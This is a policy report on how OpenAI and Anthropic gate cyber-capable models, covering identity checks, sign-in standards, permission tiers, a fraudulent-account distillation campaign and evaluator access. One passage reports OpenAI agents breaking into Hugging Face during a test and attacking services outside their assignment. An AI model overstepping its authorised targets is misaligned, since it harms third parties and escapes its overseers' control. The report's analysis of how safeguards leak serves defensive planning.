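In April, OpenAI argued for relying less on individual judgment and more on clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, with software making more of the decisions over time. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Objective criteria give a small company with no contacts at OpenAI a fairer chance of admission. The first participants named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) ranged from open-source security teams to very large companies.

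OpenAI has been much more selective with its most permissive models. It reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller set of partners and said it expected to broaden access as its verification of organizations improved (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). In September, Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would release Astra, a newer model, broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Assessing this ability takes judgment, and a large security vendor will find it easier to demonstrate than a rural hospital will.

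Objective rules can favor large companies too. A listed company already publishes an annual report and may well pay for yearly security audits. For a firm of six people, a first audit is a serious expense. Anthropic reduces this problem by keeping a separate list for smaller testing firms, with no audit required.

Any set of criteria will also produce errors. Suppose 1,000 organizations apply and 10 of them intend harm. If the checks catch 90% of the harmful applicants and wrongly reject 10% of the honest ones, the developer turns away 9 harmful organizations and 99 honest ones, and admits 1 harmful organization and 891 honest ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much damage the harmful organization could do before the developer noticed. Much of the disagreement between the two companies in April can be understood as being about the extent of that damage.

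Anthropic thought the possible damage was large enough to justify starting with a small group while partners fixed flaws and Anthropic worked on its safeguards. In August, it began offering more customers the results of Mythos 5's work, such as suggested repairs, without letting them prompt the model. It reasoned that a malicious user can do much less with a finished repair than with the model.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) let security teams apply for the level of access that suited their work. Two days later, Anthropic promised models and on-site engineers to defenders of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, and free scans to open-source projects.

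These changes address much of the complaint about large incumbents but not the complaint about power, because Anthropic still decides who gets in, together with the US government at the highest tier. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind. If that body also took over admissions, admission would no longer depend on the judgment of a firm with products to sell.

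### Employees and suppliers

Even a perfect review of an organization would reveal little about what each employee will do. Anthropic asks an in-house red team for its leader and approximate headcount, and administrators at the team's company can later add more team members without a new application. A background check may show that a new tester has no criminal record, but it cannot predict how the tester will behave after a serious dispute with a manager.

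If the 892 organizations admitted in the example above each have 25 users, the developer has given 22,300 people access. If one user in 1,000 misuses the model in a given year, that makes about 22 people, compared with the one harmful organization that got past the checks. These rates are invented, but most misuse could plausibly come from honest organizations.

OpenAI deals with this partly by contract. Its terms require each customer to guarantee that its application is true and to report important changes. The customer may give access only to staff with a valid need, and it is responsible for everything that anyone does with its approved credentials. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Because the customer could owe a very large amount, it has good reason to supervise its testers, but OpenAI still doesn't know who is using the credentials. OpenAI says in its application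 form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Suppliers are even harder for the developer to assess. Organizations whose failure could affect 100 million people tend to have many suppliers, so Glasswing's criterion probably selects partners with many outside companies to supervise. The hospital-software company's testing firm has to submit its own application, which lets Anthropic examine both businesses, but Anthropic would learn little from either application about the contractor that repairs the testers' laptops.

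## Verifying people and their sign-ins

A developer can check the individuals inside a partner organization, as well as researchers who apply on their own. People often call a user "verified" after such a check, but the word can cover three separate claims:

- this person exists and is who they claim to be
- this person is at the keyboard now
- this person means well.

Identity proofing can support the first claim and authentication can support the second, but neither supports the third. One of the hospital-software company's testers could show a genuine passport, sign in with a security key, and then use the model to attack a former employer, even though both checks worked correctly.

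### From document to record

An independent researcher applying from home usually starts by photographing her driver's license or passport with her phone. An identity-verification service uses software to examine the document's security features and check that the printed details match any barcode. The service also compares her name, date of birth and document number with a reliable source, such as the issuer's records. She then takes a selfie, and software tests whether a living person is in front of the camera and compares the face with the photo on the document. If everything matches closely enough, the service records the result and links it to her account.

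*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025) is part of SP 800-63-4, NIST's standard for proving identity online. It divides identity checks into resolution (finding the one person the details describe), validation (checking that the identity document is genuine and accurate) and verification (checking that the document belongs to the applicant).

Under the standard, the record must include the type and issuer of each document and the methods used to check it. The service must also notify the applicant at a validated address or phone number and explain what to do if the recipient never applied. A victim of identity theft may first learn of it from this notice. The record helps investigators who later need to connect an action to a person. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of changing how fast a dam releases water.

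### Levels of proofing

NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), which depend partly on the strength of the applicant's identity evidence. "Fair" evidence includes an account with a bank or phone company that checks its customers' identities. "Strong" evidence, such as a driver's license, carries a photo or other biometric and comes from an issuer under public oversight. "Superior" evidence, such as a passport with a chip, also carries the issuer's digital signature, which a computer can check.

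| Level | Evidence | How the applicant shows it is theirs | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | For example, by returning a code sent to a validated address; face matching is optional | Remote or in person |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | For example, by a face match, a video call with a trained agent, or a code sent by post | Remote or in person |
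| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | By a face match or other biometric comparison; the service also keeps a biometric sample | At a controlled site, with a trained agent present or on video |

Temoshok and colleagues designed the first level to limit automated mass sign-ups and invented identities. The second level also guards against stolen documents and basic forgeries, and the third guards against more skilled forgeries.

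The standard binds only US federal agencies, but it helps measure what a developer's check can establish. Under it, a driver's license alone reaches only the first level. A passport alone can reach the second, but only if the service checks its digital signature. Otherwise the passport counts only as "strong" evidence, and the applicant needs a second document. No check completed at home can reach the third level.

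### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Individuals go through the same ID and selfie check as a company's administrator. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the ID must be a physical, government-issued document that is legible, undamaged and unexpired. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licenses, state or provincial ID cards and national identity cards from most countries. It rejects photocopies, scans, temporary paper IDs, student cards and employee badges.

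Anthropic also rejects digital IDs, including mobile driver's licenses. This is a little surprising, because NIST allows them, and a computer can check an issuer's digital signature more reliably than a photo of a plastic card. Perhaps too few countries issue digital IDs for Anthropic to support them yet.

An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check. Persona collects and holds the ID image and the selfie. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for example when it reviews an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona may keep it.

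OpenAI uses Persona too. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a check of the applicant's government ID, a know-your-customer check, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. OpenAI considers Persona's result but makes the access decision itself. Relying on one specialist probably gives both developers a better check than either would build alone, but a serious fault at Persona could affect both programs at once.

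An individual applying for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defensive work, must secure their account before proving their identity. OpenAI requires a paid plan and at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key. The applicant then saves their recovery keys, signs in again, completes the identity check, and chooses which key to use for Daybreak. This order makes sense because proof of identity does little to protect access if a thief can easily take over the account.

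Passing all these steps does not guarantee approval. When OpenAI expanded the program in April, verified users who wanted its best security tools still had to fill in a separate application. Individuals cannot apply for Red, the tier for simulated attacks.

Most people inside a partner organization go through less identity checking. Anthropic asks for an ID from the person who submits the organization's application, and it can prompt any user for one. If the leader of the hospital-software company's red team applies, the other 69 testers may never show Anthropic a document. Anthropic then relies mainly on their employer to confirm that they exist.

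### Levels of sign-in

Identity proofing happens once, but a user may sign in every day for years. A companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets three authentication assurance levels (AALs) for sign-ins.

| Level | What the user needs | Phishing-resistant sign-in | Longest time before signing in again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | Optional | 30 days (recommended) |
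| AAL2 | Two factors, such as a password and a one-time code | The service must offer it | 24 hours (recommended) |
| AAL3 | A cryptographic key that cannot leave its device, plus a PIN, password or biometric | Required | 12 hours (required) |

NIST also recommends ending a session after an hour of inactivity at the second level and 15 minutes at the third. It allows a face or fingerprint only in combination with a physical device, because neither is secret, since people post photos of their faces online and leave fingerprints on cups.

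### Why a one-time code can fail

A one-time code is a short number that the user reads from a phone and types into a website. It protects her if someone has stolen only her password. But the code isn't tied to the developer's real site, so if she types it into a convincing fake, the fake's operator can use it at the real one. A shorter expiry time helps only a little, since computers can pass on the code almost instantly.

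A security key works differently. When the researcher registers one with a site, the key creates two linked numbers. It keeps the private number and gives the site the public one. At each later sign-in, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge, and the key returns a signature:

signature = Sign(private key, challenge + site address)

The site uses the public number to check that the right key produced the signature and that the signature covers both this challenge and the site's own address. The browser supplies the address, so the user doesn't have to notice a misspelled name. The key has no credential for a fake site's address, so the fake site's operator gets no valid signature to pass on. An old signature is useless because the next challenge will be different. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant",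 meaning the person signing in.

A passkey is the same kind of credential, and many people keep theirs on a phone or in a password manager, which may copy it to their other devices. Synced passkeys also resist phishing, but NIST bars them from its highest assurance level because the private number can leave the device. For Daybreak, OpenAI accepts a synced passkey as the second sign-in method, but at least one method has to be a physical key that never releases its private number. OpenAI checks signed information about the key's model when the user registers it.

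Account recovery can bypass even a strong sign-in, because a thief who controls someone's email can often use it to reset the passwords on their other accounts. OpenAI offers a setting that disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reported that the setting became available to all ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan, on April 30, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the company's support staff cannot recover these accounts either, so nobody can talk them into it.

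OpenAI later made the setting compulsory for individuals in Daybreak. It moved the deadline from September 1 to October 1. A user who turns the setting off can lose her approval, and must then verify her identity again before OpenAI will reconsider her. Anthropic will extend its own requirement for phishing-resistant sign-in to its lowest tier on December 15.

Even the best sign-in shows only that someone had the device and its PIN when the session began. If a tester signs in at nine and lets a colleague use her laptop at ten, the developer's records still list the tester as the user. NIST says its assurance levels protect against theft of credentials but not against users who share them on purpose, and that "very few technical controls" can detect or prevent such sharing. An API key is even weaker evidence of who is using the model, since a program can present it with no person there.

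### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, of which Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

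These figures and the attribution come from Anthropic. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The episode shows little about how well Anthropic's current ID check works, because most accounts did not have to pass one at the time. Anthropic began rolling out the check more widely in April, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. The episode does show what can happen when new accounts are easy to open. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, which it called the most commonly exploited routes. The inclusion of security research is worrying because gated previews are for the same kind of user.

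Limiting how often the same ID can be used for verification makes mass sign-ups harder. OpenAI introduced such a limit in 2025 for organizations using its API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that one ID could verify only one organization within 90 days. If Anthropic had applied that rule to every account, opening 24,000 accounts in 90 days would have required 24,000 different IDs.

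But an ID check would not have revealed the purpose of an account whose owner was a real employee of one of these companies. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, and many of the prompts looked harmless on their own. Anthropic identified the campaigns from patterns of use across many accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of requests of the same narrow kind.

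### How often remote checks are wrong

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven commercial products that check whether an ID document is genuine. Only one met the target for rejecting fraudulent documents, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine ones. None was robust, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

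Face matching did better than document checks. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 vendors' products on 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that ten of the products met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. Good face matching doesn't make up for weak document checks, because it catches people who present someone else's genuine license, but catching a forged license takes a document check.

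An earlier round of tests had given similar results. More than half of the face-matching systems had match rates above 99%. For document checks, the department withheld detailed figures to avoid helping fraudsters. Department official Arun Vemury called the error rates "quite large", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. Accuracy also depended on which state had issued the ID and which phone the applicant used. The department recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST included that figure in its standard, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

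Temoshok and colleagues allow an automated document check to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. For face matching, they allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons with another person's photo and one false rejection in 100 comparisons with the right person's photo. The error rate for any group defined by sex, age or skin tone may be at most 25% higher than the overall rate. For example, if the system wrongly rejects 0.6% of all applicants, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of any one group.

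A document check that barely meets the standard has the same error rates as the hypothetical review of 1,000 organizations described earlier. If 1% of applicants use forgeries, about 11 of every 12 people it rejects are honest. Many of them will pass on a second try with better lighting, which is why Anthropic allows several attempts. Retries also give forgers another chance, so the number of attempts needs a limit.

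Forged video and images make remote checks harder to trust. NIST added controls against them in 2025, in the first major revision of its guidelines since 2017. Services must now check the images they receive for signs of forgery and for evidence that a real camera took them. Temoshok and colleagues still consider every kind of remote proofing vulnerable to some degree, including video calls with a trained agent. For the most dangerous capabilities, a developer could require an in-person check. This would be expensive for a program with thousands of members but perhaps reasonable for Anthropic's highest tier, which allows each organization at most 25 users.

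### Privacy

Users can change a stolen password in a minute, but they cannot change their faces, and replacing a passport takes weeks. TechRadar found that some Claude users worried about where their documents would end up. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also allowed Persona to use the data to improve its own fraud prevention.

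It is reasonable to worry that ID documents collected for verification could be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an intruder had accessed user data through an outside customer support company and may have obtained government ID photos of about 70,000 users. Discord said the company had the photos because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. A safety measure had required those users to submit their documents.

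Appeals are a weak point because staff need to look at the original images, sometimes long after the automated check. Anthropic's arrangement avoids a second set of copies, but Persona's store is still a valuable target, and anyone who can open it to review appeals needs careful supervision. Deleting images early is the safest option. The first two levels of NIST's standard require a service to record which document it checked and how, which it can do without keeping the image. But investigators may want to re-examine a document that later turns out to be false, and early deletion would prevent that.

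### People who cannot pass

Some honest researchers have no acceptable document. Their passport may have expired, or a theft may have left them with only a temporary paper ID. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that services provide trusted referees, trained staff with the authority to decide unusual cases. They also suggest accepting applicant references, people who can vouch for an applicant. A well-known maintainer of open-source software with a lapsed passport could probably find a dozen colleagues to vouch for them. Anthropic lets people who have used up their verification attempts ask its staff to review their case. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain why it failed. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, whatever documents the applicant has.

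Hardware keys exclude people too. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that they could hinder equal access and may be difficult for users with limited dexterity or vision. A key that fits only a USB-C port will not work with every phone. Losing a key is also a bigger problem than forgetting a password. A researcher who still has a recovery key must wait 48 hours before she can complete OpenAI's account recovery, and one who has lost every key may never get her account back.

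Developers can also make mistakes in verification. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologized and invited the account owners to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

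## Permission tiers and what changes between them

Once developers know who a user is, they mostly use tiers to decide how much that user may do. A tier can offer a different model, or the same model with looser safeguards. The developer can loosen the safeguards for one subject only, so that a penetration tester gets help with exploits but not with pathogens. It can also vary when access starts and how long it lasts. Google let vetted defenders use Gemini 4 Argon first when it launched the model in September, as Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Tiers can also differ in how much of a model's workings users can see. Nearly all customers see only the model's answers, while outside safety testers can sometimes examine the calculations behind them.

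Loosening safeguards can mean switching off filters outside the model or removing refusals that the model learned in training. The filters screen requests and answers, and the developer can switch them off for one customer and leave them on for another. The refusals stay in place when the filters are off. To remove them, the developer usually has to train another version of the model.

### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

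In April, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of a Mythos-class model. Less than three months later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. When a Fable 5 user makes a risky request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

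Suppose a programmer at the hospital-software company asks Fable to tidy up the code of a login page, and then to write an exploit for a flaw in it. Fable does the first job, and the system sends the second to Opus 4.8, which isn't capable enough to complete the riskiest requests. If the filter misjudges a harmless question, the programmer gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Dianne Penn, who heads product management at Anthropic's research and labs groups, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Some legitimate science and security work would therefore go to Opus 4.8, though Anthropic expected this to happen less over time.

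Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same relationship. Anthropic's published scores partly show how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. It lists only Mythos scores for cybersecurity and protein design. The safeguards presumably reduce Fable's performance much more in those areas, since they are the ones the safeguards are meant to cover.

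The same results suggest that a model's safeguards matter more than its name. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 is therefore about as strong at this work as a model that Anthropic kept from the public, which is a good reason for Anthropic's verification program to cover its Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

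### GPT-5.4-Cyber and its successors

OpenAI changed the model itself. In April it trained GPT-5.4 further to refuse legitimate security work less often, and called the result GPT-5.4-Cyber. It could also reverse-engineer compiled programs, which lets an analyst look for malware or flaws without the source code. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. The company thought its existing safeguards were enough for broad release of its ordinary models, but that models trained to be more permissive needed tighter control.

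A preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure followed in May, and OpenAI announced the full version in June (*Daybreak*, 2026). OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to be much more capable.

An example from OpenAI shows how responses differed across the three access levels it offered that May. The user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers harmless alternatives, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks for a test against a live address, GPT-5.5 declines even with Trusted Access and suggests ways to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the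 attack and uses it to break into a test server.

The request contained no evidence that the user had the right to attack that address. GPT-5.5-Cyber helped because OpenAI had already approved the user and the user had promised to stay within authorized systems.

In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and measured how often its models complete requests for advanced security work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

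| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this adds only half a percentage point for these requests because the model itself still refuses. Almost all the difference comes from retraining. The test provides little evidence about Blue's value for everyday defense, such as investigating a break-in, where the filters may well have been the main obstacle.

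Retraining has drawbacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did better at turning a browser flaw into a full exploit within the test's standard limit of 300 turns. Testers may therefore be better off with Sol, the less permissive model, if it accepts their requests. But the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but it is consistent with the earlier models' low completion rates.

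### An honest user and an agent that oversteps

A permissive model can also do something its user never asked for. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a task in a test environment. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, to keep to the targets a researcher has authorized.

To test whether a model would stay within its assignment, OpenAI gave it a hard task and placed deliberately vulnerable services around it. Attacking any of those services counted as a violation. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber had none. At the older model's rate, a team that ran 200 such jobs would expect violations in about 11. Real assignments probably involve fewer easy targets than this test, but a tier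 system still needs to allow for models attacking systems outside their assignment. Stricter checks on the user's identity and purpose would not have prevented any of the violations in the test.

GPT-6 Cyber is the first model in its series that OpenAI rates "Critical", its top level of cyber risk. GPT-6 Astra, the model it is based on, has the same rating. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. An early campaign using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated high severity.

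### Which design leaks more?

Both companies now sell the public a model with underlying skills close to those of their restricted one, but the two designs would fail differently. The main danger with Fable is that its filter will miss a risky request, because the model behind it is as capable as Mythos. A separate model such as GPT-6 Cyber avoids this, since an unapproved user cannot reach it however they word a request. But someone who steals an approved account gets a model that rarely refuses. Mythos has a similar weakness to the extent that Anthropic has lifted its safeguards. OpenAI also has to rely on Astra's filters and refusals, so it must guard the public model as well as the separate permissive one.

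A separate model also needs its own testing. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber with a summary of its risk assessment and promised to publish the full system card, a detailed safety report, later. With one shared model, a developer can do much of the testing once but must still test each set of safeguards.

In OpenAI's developer documentation, *Daybreak Red* is an alias, a fixed name that OpenAI can point at whichever cyber model it chooses. In September it pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The alias saves customers from rewriting their programs for each release, but it also makes it easy for an approval based on one model's risks to carry over to a stronger model. OpenAI avoided that with GPT-6 Cyber, at least initially, by offering it to only some of the customers who already had access to Daybreak Red.

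### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 6, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access. Anthropic now describes three:

| Tier | Allowed work | Intended users | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, responding to break-ins, malware analysis, building attack detection, checking and ranking reported flaws | Security staff, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, researchers | Organizations and individuals |
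| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, imitating real attackers, building attack tools and exploits | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is offensive | Organizations |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks | Organizations |

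All three tiers offer the same models, including the Mythos models, but the safeguards allow different requests in each tier. An independent researcher in the lowest tier can therefore use Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity, but not to build attack tools. The higher tiers also limit the number of users.

Anthropic recommends giving different tiers to different staff within a company. At the hospital-software company, the 70 testers would need Red Team Access. Developers who regularly repair security flaws and analysts who watch for break-ins would have Defense Access. Salespeople would have none of these tiers. The company probably has no use for Specialized Access. A hospital's medicine-ordering program is important to patients, but Anthropic intends that tier for systems that a whole country or industry depends on.

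Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything requested with stated malicious intent. The last rule applies only to people who reveal their intentions. The ban on denial-of-service attacks also affects some honest work, since companies pay testers to find out how much traffic their websites can withstand.

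The boundary between the two lower tiers looks hard to enforce. Defense Access covers confirming that a reported flaw is real, and Red Team Access covers developing exploits. But the most convincing way to confirm a flaw is often to exploit it, so a small working exploit could plausibly fall under either tier. The hospital company's developers will sometimes have requests blocked that they consider routine, and they will have to hand the job to a tester.

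### OpenAI's tiers in late 2026

OpenAI's arrangement has changed several times since February. By early November it looked like this:

| Access | Models | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Default | General models, including GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on | Everyday work and some defensive tasks |
| Daybreak Blue | General models with safeguards adjusted for defenders; early Astra access for a growing group | Finding flaws, reviewing code, malware analysis, responding to break-ins, checking repairs |
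| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers | Authorized vulnerability research, confirming exploits, simulated attacks |

Red also has a separate group for defenders of critical infrastructure. Riley reports that OpenAI was opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer and extending early Astra access in Blue to more organizations and to individual researchers. Astra had been generally available since September, so "early access" presumably means a version with fewer limits on security work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the public version handles defensive tasks but does not give everyone the same access to the model's cyber skills.

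OpenAI's Blue tier roughly matches Anthropic's Defense Access, and its Red tier covers much of what Anthropic calls Red Team Access. The largest difference is who gets the restricted models. Anthropic includes Mythos in every tier and varies the safeguards by tier, whereas OpenAI reserves its specially trained cyber models for Red.

OpenAI can also move a user, without an application, to what is in effect a tier below the default. OpenAI says it trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This lets the company respond to weak evidence of misuse without closing an account. However, an honest tester whose work resembles an attack could be flagged by mistake, and would then get less help from the model than an anonymous new user.

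### Separate access for biologists

Mythos 5.2 is highly capable in biology as well as security, but Anthropic's cyber tiers loosen only the cyber safeguards. A penetration tester with Specialized Access still has the usual limits on biology. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to advanced capabilities in their field. A vaccine researcher doesn't need to write exploits, so the matching arrangement would relax only the biology limits.

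The main reason to grant cybersecurity and biology access separately is that being trustworthy in one is weak evidence of being trustworthy in the other. Being credited publicly with finding a software flaw doesn't show that someone can handle a dangerous pathogen safely. Separation also limits the damage from a stolen account. An intruder who gets into the hospital company's testing workspace could ask for exploits, but the biology safeguards would still apply to questions about pathogens.

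As in cybersecurity, the main difference between the restricted models and the others seems to be their safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6% on a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common early step in drug development.

Splitting access by subject causes problems for work that spans two fields. A team that secures the software of a DNA synthesizer may have to describe both a software flaw and the DNA sequences that the machine should block. Cybersecurity approval covers the discussion of the flaw but not of the sequences.

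### What outside evaluators need

Safety evaluators may need more access than even the highest customer tier provides, because they want to know the worst a model could do. When the safeguards on an ordinary account block a request, evaluators cannot tell whether the model could have completed it.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

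With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the answers, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The developer may also provide a version without refusals or filters. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it.

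Log-probabilities are useful because they reveal near misses. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question wrongly in all 20 attempts. A black-box evaluator might conclude that it cannot answer. But if the model had a 4% probability of answering correctly each time, it would miss all 20 times with probability 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. An evaluator who could see the 4% would know that an attacker could get the answer by asking repeatedly.

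Information can include details of the training data, the developer's own test results and how its safeguards work. It helps evaluators find gaps in the developer's tests. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
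| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The access levels are intended partly to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

The time evaluators get varies just as much, from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with so little time can run existing tests but can hardly design new ones or find out why a test failed, so deep access is much less useful.

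Deeper access also increases the damage that a dishonest or careless evaluator could do. Someone with a version that never refuses could use it to plan an attack. An evaluator who works for several developers might accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controls from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of what each evaluator opened. A developer can also offer some internal measurements through an API without handing over the weights. The risks do seem manageable for grey-box access, but this is less certain for white-box access because some of the privacy tools that would help are still slow and awkward to run on large models.

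Even when a developer is willing to share a model with an evaluator, a government may ask it not to. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government evaluators in both the United States and Britain. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the report to Kelly's publication when the story ran. This was the second such case for Anthropic that month.

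The request was reportedly for a delay, not a permanent ban. But the models were already public, so the delay took away the institute's chance to find problems before release. It could still have tested them as an ordinary customer, with the filters on and the usual request limits. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tests can hide what a model is capable of.

### Few tiers or many

A program with a single level gives every approved user the same permissions, including people who need only a small part of them. Suppose a developer could rank security tasks by risk from 1 to 12, and that users' needs were spread evenly over the scale. With *k* equal tiers, each user may do everything up to the top of their tier, and the average user has permission for

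(12/*k* − 1) / 2

steps more than they need. That is 5.5 steps with one tier, 1.5 with three and 0.5 with six. Going from one tier to three removes 4 unnecessary steps, and going from three to six removes only 1 more. The scale is imaginary, but the pattern is a reason to expect most of the benefit from the first few tiers.

Each extra tier also adds a boundary that reviewers and filters have to apply. The developer has to decide what evidence to ask for, then adjust and test another set of safeguards. Applicants have to work out which tier fits them, and many will ask for the highest one they can get because they are tired of refusals.

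Approved users still get refusals. According to OpenAI, security researchers who had passed the stricter vetting for GPT-5.5-Cyber complained that it persistently refused their requests. When a tier blocks the work it was designed for, it pushes people into the tier above, which gives them permissions they don't need.

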